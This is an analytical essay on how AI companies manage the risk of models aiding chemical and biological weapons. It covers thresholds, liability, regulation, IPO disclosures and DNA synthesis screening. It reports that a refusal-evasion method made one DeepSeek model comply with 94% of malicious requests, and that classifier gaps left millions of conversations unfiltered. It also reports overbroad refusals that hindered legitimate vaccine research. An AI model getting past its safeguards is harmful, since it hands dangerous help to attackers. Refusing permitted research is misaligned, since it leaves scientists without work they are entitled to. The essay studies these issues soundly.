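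Outsiders could check these decisions more easily if companies said in advance which results would change their minds. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have put it above. He describes the process as collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes". OpenAI has a new test of how much simulated laboratory work a model can do alone, but admits it doesn't yet know what result should worry it.

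Companies could reply that fixed numbers can also give odd results, as Amazon's did for radiological and biological attacks. Judgement can avoid such mistakes, but it also lets a company move a threshold when its model gets close to crossing it. The company should therefore at least explain what evidence would change its judgement.

Companies can also weaken the commitments themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, and make sure it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*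 (2026), the company is now rewriting the framework because most of the text dates from 2023, when the critical levels that models are now reaching were only hypothetical.

Anthropic made a bigger change when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the May 2025 version, it could release a model that had crossed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place, and had to pause development if it couldn't make the model safe enough. Anthropic dropped that pledge, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

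The argument has some merit, but any company could have paused without a policy saying so. The old pledge was valuable because it bound Anthropic when pausing would be most expensive. The new policy leaves outsiders with less to enforce, although it does require regular reports on the risk from all of Anthropic's models, which give them more to criticise.

### Do developers worry about the wrong attackers?

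In the TIME opinion article *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) accuse the industry of concentrating too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". Rebecca Hersman used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson works on biosecurity policy. They think companies neglect states and organised terrorist groups, and publish too little about whether their models could help with chemical weapons or improvised explosives.

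They also argue that a test about viruses can't replace the others, because making a nerve agent involves entirely different steps. A company that watches only for pandemics might also miss an early warning, since someone who uses AI to plan a chemical attack could be rehearsing for a biological one. They think part of the problem is that companies lack classified intelligence and governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. They recommend partnerships to combine the two, much as Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency had done on a smaller scale.

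Developers can reasonably answer that they put contagious diseases first because those could kill the most people. Anthropic's system card, published four months after the article, addresses some of the criticism. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams rather than loners, and the card discusses theft by states. It also covers chemical weapons, including a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. The model gave the seven significant help, but their plans still depended on untested physics and production steps that it couldn't solve.

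That trial had only three people in its comparison group, so it provides much weaker evidence than the biology trials, which had dozens of participants. The card's weapons tests also leave out explosives. The recent attackers who consulted chatbots would have found explosives much easier to use than a virus.

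## Why do some companies accept the cost and others not?

Testing a model for weapons risk costs money even when the model passes. The company has to pay specialists, run trials and turn away some customers whose questions were harmless. An early research version of Anthropic's classifiers added about 24% to the computing power used to run a model, though a later version added about 1%. No American or European law required a safety framework when Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. Other developers with similar products published theirs much later or not at all.

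### What the profit motive leaves out

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The usual example is factory smoke, which neither the factory nor its customers pay for. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) applies the idea to AI and CBRN weapons. If a chatbot slightly raises the chance of a biological attack, the subscription price doesn't reflect that risk to strangers.

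Companies still have some reason to prevent harm, because victims can sue and customers can leave. But the owners of a company can't lose more than the company is worth. If V is its value and H is the harm, then

share of the harm that the owners don't bear = 1 − V/H

If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of harm, 90% of the harm exceeds the company's entire worth. Harm on that scale is plausible. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, including the value of lost lives and health.

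Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of such a disaster by 1 in 10,000. On average, it would save the world $1 billion a year (0.0001 × $10 trillion), but it would save the owners only $100 million. If it cost $300 million a year, it would be worth the money for the world as a whole, but a company that cared only about profit would leave it out.

Even that example overstates the owners' incentive, because it assumes that a disaster would certainly wipe out the company. If lawsuits, regulators or departing customers had only a one in five chance of doing so, the safeguard would be worth $20 million to the owners, and they would leave 98% of the harm out of their calculation.

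Anthropic is close to the company in the example. It was worth about $1.1 trillion at the price it set for its November share sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Victims could collect far less than that, because most of the value comes from investors' hope of future profits and would vanish after a disaster. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, or 1.3% of $10 trillion.

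Insurance often fills this kind of gap, since insurers charge careless customers more. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. American nuclear power stations had the same problem in the 1950s, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which set up a compensation system and capped the industry's liability. AI has no similar arrangement.

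Pan and Cheng propose a global tax on AI products that would rise with each product's potential contribution to CBRN risks. Developers could reduce the tax by adding safeguards, or offset it by building tools that help inspectors and customs officers. Such a tax is the standard remedy for an externality, but someone must put a price on the risk. A carbon tax works because people can measure carbon dioxide emissions, but estimates of the marginal risk from a chatbot can differ by a factor of millions depending on the assumptions. Pan and Cheng acknowledge that this risk may be impossible to quantify.

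The calculation explains why the market produces too little caution, but it is poor at explaining which companies are careful. It predicts that the richest companies will take the most care because they have the most to lose. Meta was worth well over $1 trillion in 2025, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of that, yet Anthropic had published weapons thresholds more than a year earlier. The people who run a company would also suffer in a pandemic, which gives them a reason for caution that doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

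### Section 230 and text that a model writes

US law gives social networks unusually strong protection from lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts bomb-making instructions on Facebook, victims can generally sue the person who wrote them but not Meta. The law also protects services that remove material in good faith, so a company can moderate its site without becoming responsible for what it misses.

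A chatbot's answer is harder to attribute to somebody else. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, and the company's model composes the answer to a user's question. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would go beyond what the law protects. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it wasn't meant to cover such text.

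A developer could argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote. Courts have protected search engines that show extracts from web pages, and a chatbot that copies a paragraph from a website does something similar. In a 2008 case about the housing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court asked whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. By that test, a developer has its weakest defence when its model gives advice that nobody has published, such as why a particular person's experiment failed. Such advice also adds the most to what a search engine provides.

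A company that loses the protection of Section 230 could still win the lawsuit. Victims of an attack would have to show that the company was negligent or its product defective, and that the attack wouldn't have happened without that failing. The company would blame the attacker and point out that the information was already available in libraries. In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided an Islamic State attack by hosting the group's material. The Court didn't rely on Section 230. It ruled that the companies hadn't knowingly given the attack enough help.

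The best-known early lawsuits over chatbots concern suicide, which is a simpler case than harm to third parties because the victim was the user. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death proceed, and allowed some of her claims to treat the app as a product. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court ruled on whether the app was a product.

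This legal difference gives AI developers, but not social networks, a reason to look for dangerous answers. It probably explains only part of the developers' behaviour. A lawyer worried about lawsuits would start with common harms such as suicide, defamation and bad medical advice. Damages for a weapon that killed a million people would bankrupt the company whether it owed $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

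### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on catastrophic risk from AI. A developer that trains a frontier model and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The largest fine is $1 million per violation.

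New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar measure, Senate Bill 315. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation.

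The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Every company that signs it must examine four risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the law's requirements by other means.

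The maximum European fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, so 3% of that alone would be about $1 billion. California's $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Both fines are far smaller than the harm in the example, but they can apply before anyone has died, whereas a lawsuit usually requires that someone has already been harmed.

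None of these laws generally requires a company to tell the police about a user who seems to be planning an attack. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but in an emergency that threatens someone's life, it only permits them to hand over a user's messages. So OpenAI could ban users who had asked about biological weapons without reporting them. A general duty to report would have drawbacks too, since companies afraid of punishment might report thousands of novelists and nursing students.

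The law can also stop a product completely. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a US export-control directive. Export controls also once kept the Power Mac out of more than 50 countries. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the most capable closed models' weights, but it abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

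A suspension can cost far more than a fine. Anthropic earned about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $127 million a day. If the two models had accounted for 1% of that, a one-day suspension would have cost more than the maximum fine in California. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep the government's trust, but they could also become less candid if they come to think that publishing alarming test results makes a suspension more likely.

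The law helps explain why later companies published frameworks and why older ones keep publishing them, as OpenAI did with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The first developers published theirs before any of these rules existed, so the law can't explain why they started.

### Beliefs and official contacts

Many founders of these companies feared AI before they had anything to sell. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI out of concern for safety, according to *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10%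 to 25%.

Staff seem to hold similar views. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The State of AI, and put the chance above 10% within a decade.

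These statements mostly concern AI systems that act on their own, so they are only indirect evidence of concern about weapons misuse. But someone who already thinks AI could kill everyone is unlikely to dismiss the idea that it might help a terrorist. Such beliefs also affect hiring, and a company whose researchers would resign over a reckless release has a practical reason to avoid one, even if its chief executive cares only about money.

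Believing that AI is dangerous isn't enough, however. Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, helped found OpenAI partly for that reason, and supported a Californian safety bill in 2024 that most large AI companies opposed. But his company, xAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and the following month xAI published a report that covered biological and chemical weapons.

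Contact with security agencies is a weaker explanation. Officials know things about weapons that companies don't, and Anthropic couldn't have built its nuclear classifier without the National Nuclear Security Administration. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a US government institute test their models before release, but both companies had already published weapons thresholds. They probably sought out the agencies mainly because they were already worried.

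Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons fits this order of events. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, as Nolan explains. Anthropic accepted a large commercial loss over a principle, though the dispute wasn't about helping terrorists, and that makes it hard to describe the company as simply doing what security officials want.

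### Caution as a commercial advantage

Safety can also bring in business. An Associated Press report in Mint describes Anthropic as courting business customers by stressing its concern for safety. A bank choosing a chatbot probably worries more about leaked data and wrong answers than about pandemics, but it may trust a company more on those problems if the company also takes pandemics seriously.

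In 2025 Anthropic argued that its own rules gave it a commercial reason to work on safety, because its policy then made some releases wait for safeguards and it would lose customers if that work was late. It hoped rivals would then compete to build better safeguards, which it called a "race to the top". TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* noted that the policies were voluntary and a company could drop them whenever it liked. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than a year later.

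Caution also has a direct cost, because a company can earn a lot from customers it says it doesn't want. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months. Most of these customers probably weren't dangerous, and many may have been other AI developers training models on Claude's answers.

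Shareholders could make this worse. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe whenever OpenAI released a better chatbot. Anthropic is unusually protected from that pressure. Its seven founders together control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so other shareholders can complain or sell their shares but can't take over the board.

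Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. This duty doesn't fully correct the externality, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, and a victim of an attack couldn't. Companies can also adopt or abandon this legal form without much difficulty. OpenAI's main business is a public benefit corporation, and xAI was one until it gave up the status in 2024.

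### Making AI does not make a company careful

The table shows how differently AI developers behaved up to the end of 2025.

| Developer | First thresholds for help with weapons | EU code of practice | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | signed | closed |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | signed | mostly closed |
| Google | May 2024 | signed | closed, except for smaller models |
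| Meta | February 2025 | refused to sign | downloadable for its Llama models |
| xAI | February 2025, in draft | signed only the safety chapter | closed at first, with some older models downloadable |
| DeepSeek | none | did not sign | downloadable |

Meta's executives have generally been less worried about catastrophe. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, repeatedly dismissed fears that AI might wipe out humanity. Meta did test Llama 4 for help with CBRN weapons, but published little about the results. Its 2025 framework reserved its highest level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. That standard is hard to meet because an attacker can usually get help some other way. Meta refused to sign the European code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

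DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download and alter. Pan and Cheng thought this made it impossible to detect misuse of such a model or enforce its safeguards. Amodei said soon afterwards that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other on one of Anthropic's tests of whether a model gives out rare information about biological weapons. A US government institute later reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek's safeguards in general. When it used a common method of evading refusals, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Neither source is neutral, since Amodei is a competitor and the US government regards China as a rival in AI.

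DeepSeek had reasons to behave differently. It was a small company competing for attention with much richer ones, and free downloads are a good way to attract it. An American victim would struggle to sue it. Chinese chatbot rules at the time focused more on political content and public order than on weapons. DeepSeek did, however, sign a set of voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, along with 16 other Chinese companies.

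Law, money and belief could each explain DeepSeek's behavior, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Meta and Anthropic are a better comparison because both are American and subject to the same courts. Meta is larger, has more to lose and was already used to public criticism, so liability and reputation should have made it the more careful of the two. The clearest remaining differences are what their leaders believed and how they planned to make money. Meta gave its models away to support an advertising business, while Anthropic sold access and had no reason to publish its weights.

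Commercial incentives also change over time, and even cautious developers have lapses. Anthropic began using classifiers against biological weapons on its newest models in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company later disclosed that the classifiers hadn't covered 133 million conversations with contractors, a gap that lasted until April 2026. OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after it did poorly in safety tests.

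### What companies tell investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a document describing its business and its risks. In its filing, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic says that its most capable models have shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. The quotation comes from *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

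Anthropic adds that people might bypass its safeguards or that the safeguards might "fail to operate as intended", according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* mentions that someone might disable a classifier by accident, and that how thoroughly Anthropic checks its customers depends on how they access the model.

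Much of the press coverage focused on the length of Anthropic's risk factors section. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the section has 69,800 words. Facebook (now Meta) used 15,600 in 2012. Anthropic's section took up 93 pages, about 28% of its filing. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%, to risk factors in its 2026 filing, although it also has to warn investors about rocket failures.

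Length is weak evidence of danger or of candour. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, nearly three-quarters as many as Anthropic, though nobody thinks it is comparably likely to end civilisation. Filings have grown since 2012, and lawyers have every reason to add to them, because an unnecessary warning costs almost nothing and investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important omission without proving that anybody meant to deceive them, which can be very expensive. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary matters such as its suppliers and $900 billion of long-term commitments, mostly for computing.

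Facebook warned in 2012 that it might lose users, earn too little from people on mobile phones, depend too heavily on the games company Zynga, or mishandle personal data. It didn't warn that Facebook could help somebody make a weapon of mass destruction. Its lawyers had the same incentive to include every plausible danger, so presumably they either thought this one implausible or didn't think of it.

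Anthropic also warns that the models "have demonstrated" these abilities, whereas most risk factors describe something that may happen. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for presenting the misuse of personal data as only a possibility when, they alleged, it had already occurred. Companies now have good reason to say when a risk is no longer hypothetical. Anthropic would have had particular trouble leaving this risk out because it had already published hundreds of pages about it.

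But documents written for investors cover harm to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that AI's dangers appear in the filing only as possible costs to Anthropic. The filing even lists the company's openness as a risk, because its statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation". He wants Anthropic to publish a second statement about costs to everyone else. In the example of the $10 trillion harm, a filing would need to disclose only the $1 trillion that shareholders could lose, not the other $9 trillion.

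### The charge that the warnings are self-serving

Critics say that the warnings are advertising, since a product that could help destroy a city must be very powerful. They also say that developers exaggerate the danger to get regulations that only large companies can afford, which economists call regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued in 2023 that some large companies were promoting fears of extinction to avoid competing with open models. LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

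Some evidence supports the charge of regulatory capture. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, and a licence is a classic barrier to new competitors. Anthropic has long supported limits on sales of advanced chips to China, which would hurt DeepSeek and other rivals as well as the Chinese army. Rules against releasing model weights would hurt companies that give their models away and help those that sell access.

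Compliance also costs small companies proportionally more. A safety law that cost $10 million a year to meet would take half the revenue of a company that brings in $20 million, but a very small share of Anthropic's. SB 53 avoids this because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which the same cost would be at most 2%. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and pointed to this exemption when it answered Sacks. If Anthropic were trying to crush start-ups, it would have wanted the law to apply to them.

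The industry's lobbying doesn't look much like a joint plan either. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's earlier and stricter safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. By early 2026 Anthropic had given $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour AI regulation, while OpenAI's president was among the donors to a rival group that opposes strict state rules. OpenAI's record is more awkward because it asked for regulation in general and then opposed a specific bill.

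The charge that these warnings are advertising is harder to test, because a sincere warning can also be good publicity. The most convincing proof would be private messages in which executives dismissed the risk they described in public. Lawsuits showed that tobacco companies did the opposite, publicly denying a danger they privately accepted. No messages dismissing the risk of weapons misuse seem to have emerged, although a company that had them would try to keep them private.

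Fable 5's broad classifiers are the next best evidence, because they annoyed paying scientists and sent some of their work to an older model. A company that wanted only publicity could have warned about dangerous biology without restricting its customers. The 11-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers supports the critics a little, since it suggests that the company's practice was less careful than its announcements. But Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, which a company interested only in publicity would probably not have done.

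If the warnings were a sales pitch, they should also have been strongest when the company was raising money. Mills calls Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company played down the danger "quite a lot" in the same document and was trying to sound as normal as possible. Investors' reaction doesn't settle whether the warnings were a sales pitch, because Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, but at a much lower total value than the $2 trillion under discussion in early October.

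A motive to exaggerate also isn't evidence that a claim is false. Many academics and officials who don't sell chatbots share the worry about biology, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. The critics have interests too. LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away, and Ng invests in AI start-ups. The uplift trials, though flawed, are better evidence about the danger than anyone's motives.

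## Is the model the right place to stop a weapon?

A chatbot can advise someone who wants a biological weapon, but that person still has to get materials and equipment, succeed in the laboratory and release the agent. Others have a chance to intervene at each step. Some critics think these steps are better places to stop an attack than the model, and that singling out the companies behind a general-purpose tool makes little sense.

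Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have argued this most fully. They first made the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), a post in their newsletter, and expanded it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology.

### The argument step by step

Their argument runs roughly like this:

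1. Whether a piece of advice is harmful usually depends on who wants it and why.
2. A model often doesn't know this, and an attacker can hide it.
3. A model that has to decide anyway will refuse many harmless requests, grant some harmful ones, or both.
4. Advice alone kills nobody, because the attacker still has to obtain things and use them.
5. Defences at those later steps work no matter where the advice came from.
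6. The main defences against misuse should therefore be at the later steps.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A phishing email reads like any other urgent email. The malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Spam filters and browser warnings catch the same attack while still letting people use the model to write legitimate emails.

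Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of biology. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask about is ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping one. They accept that bioterrorists will probably find some use for chatbots, but they don't think this makes bioterrorism an AI risk, any more than it is an internet risk.

### What a developer can know that a model can't

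The prediction about refusals has held up well, judging by Claude Fable 5's broad restrictions on biology. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research* describes a case in which ChatGPT and Claude limited what they would say about strains of Lassa virus in Nigeria, while DeepSeek helped design parts of a possible vaccine. This is one researcher's account, but it illustrates both problems with refusals: they hinder legitimate work, and a user can often go to another model.

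Phishing is a favourable example for the argument, though. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Detailed instructions for making a dangerous virus more contagious come close to being this kind of content. Very few people have a good reason to want them, and those people could usually prove who they are.

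The claim about missing context is also more convincing when applied to a model than to the company that runs it. A model may receive only one question, but the company can review everything an account has asked and require customers to identify themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think it is far easier to spot abuse afterwards from hundreds of queries than to build safety into a model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving sensitive answers only to verified users, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI now do for biologists.

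So the argument is stronger against relying on refusals than against expecting anything of developers. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe reached a similar view in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), which recommends deciding case by case where each safeguard works best. The original argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers can't see the context either.

Checking context also has a drawback. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a system with access to a user's personal information creates new security risks, since someone could steal the information. Anthropic's storage of business customers' conversations is a mild example of this risk.

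### How companies check orders for DNA

DNA synthesis is a good test of the argument because it is one of the later steps where Narayanan and Kapoor want defences. A laboratory can send a genetic sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus this way, from chemicals and a published sequence. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private organisations then took the first steps to prevent misuse. Several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on voluntary rules.

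In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, explains how suppliers screen orders. They compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of the order matches, they look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor. An order for part of a dangerous virus's genome is much more specific than a question about cell culture, and few people have a reason to place such an order. The supplier also knows the customer's name and delivery address and has time to make enquiries, whereas a chatbot has to answer within seconds.

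But Gammack calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. AI developers face the same problem when a less careful rival offers a similar model.

### What the law requires, and what it leaves out

Until recently, American rules were fairly weak. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government web page, describes a 2024 policy that made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy in May 2025. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

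Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- check who its customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

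Fifty nucleotides is very short, since even poliovirus, which has a small genome, has about 7,500. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. These must block any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised, with a limited exception for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy also doesn't take full effect until October 2027, NIST's part depends on funding, and a later president could change it.

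Congress could close the main gap by requiring suppliers to screen orders and customers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department impose that requirement, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill would cover all suppliers selling to American customers and would test them with simulated attacks. Neither that bill nor a similar House bill had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged Congress to combine them and pass the result early in its next term.

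American rules can't directly bind a foreign supplier with only foreign customers. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that requiring screening as a condition of selling in the United States could spread the practice abroad, because foreign suppliers want American business.

### How well does screening work?

In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, 36 of 38 DNA suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers had arranged the test with the FBI, and the fragments were harmless on their own. The result shows that a skilled person could get past the suppliers' screening at the time. It doesn't mean that screening would miss 95% of attackers, since most would know less about it than these researchers did.

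AI may make screening harder. Most screening programs flag sequences that resemble known threats, and AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different but its function stays the same. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft used freely available tools to design tens of thousands of altered versions of toxins and other dangerous proteins. Some screening programs missed many of them. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it isn't clear how many would have worked.

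This is a problem for the claim that existing defences will work just as well against an attacker who has AI. Defenders can use AI too, as Microsoft's update showed, but someone has to make the updates and suppliers have to install them. American rules are moving towards screening for what a sequence does. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, expected the change on 13 October and complained that officials still hadn't issued the guidance they had promised suppliers.

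An attacker also has many suppliers to choose from. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Joshua Monrad and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio set targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% screen, that 90% of those recognise a particular dangerous order, and that an attacker picks companies at random. The chance that one company stops the order is

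0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

An attacker who could try three companies without consequences would have a 63% chance of success (1 − 0.72³). If the first company to spot the order reported it and the police stepped in, the chance would stay at 28%. Reporting is therefore nearly as important as refusing. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from finding out which companies are lax, since someone who knew wouldn't have to pick at random.

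Finally, screening only helps against people who order DNA. The Rajneeshee cult, Aum Shinrikyo and whoever sent the anthrax letters didn't.

### Why rival AI developers asked for mandatory screening

On 3 June 2026, a large group of scientists, executives and former officials published an open letter, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) has the full text. The signatories include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer.

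They gave two main reasons for screening DNA orders. Scientists have known for decades that DNA suppliers are a weak point, so the case for it doesn't depend on any view of AI. AI is also improving so fast that lack of knowledge may soon be much less of an obstacle to attackers. They called the evidence about the current danger "genuinely mixed", which is more cautious than most headlines about AI and bioweapons. They also wanted suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat assembled from pieces that each looked harmless.

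The letter was easy for AI developers to sign because another industry would pay for the screening. The heads of DNA companies, including Gammack, signed too, since a law would stop careless rivals from undercutting them. Their support is a partial answer to the cynical view that AI developers were passing on responsibility for their own products. Josh Wentzel, who also signed, called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune.

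Amodei doesn't treat screening as a substitute for testing models either. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes mandatory outside tests of the most capable models for four dangers, including biological weapons, and would let the government block a release.

Kapoor also signed the letter, which suggests that the two sides disagree less about DNA than about chatbots. The developers want barriers in both places, while Narayanan and Kapoor want most of the effort to go into the later barriers.

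### Several partial barriers

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that no single barrier is good enough, so it's worth having more than one. Suppose that 90% of would-be attackers fail to get the help they need from a chatbot because of its safeguards, and that DNA screening also stops 90%. If the two barriers are independent, meaning that getting past one tells you nothing about a person's chance of getting past the other, the share that gets through is

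0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

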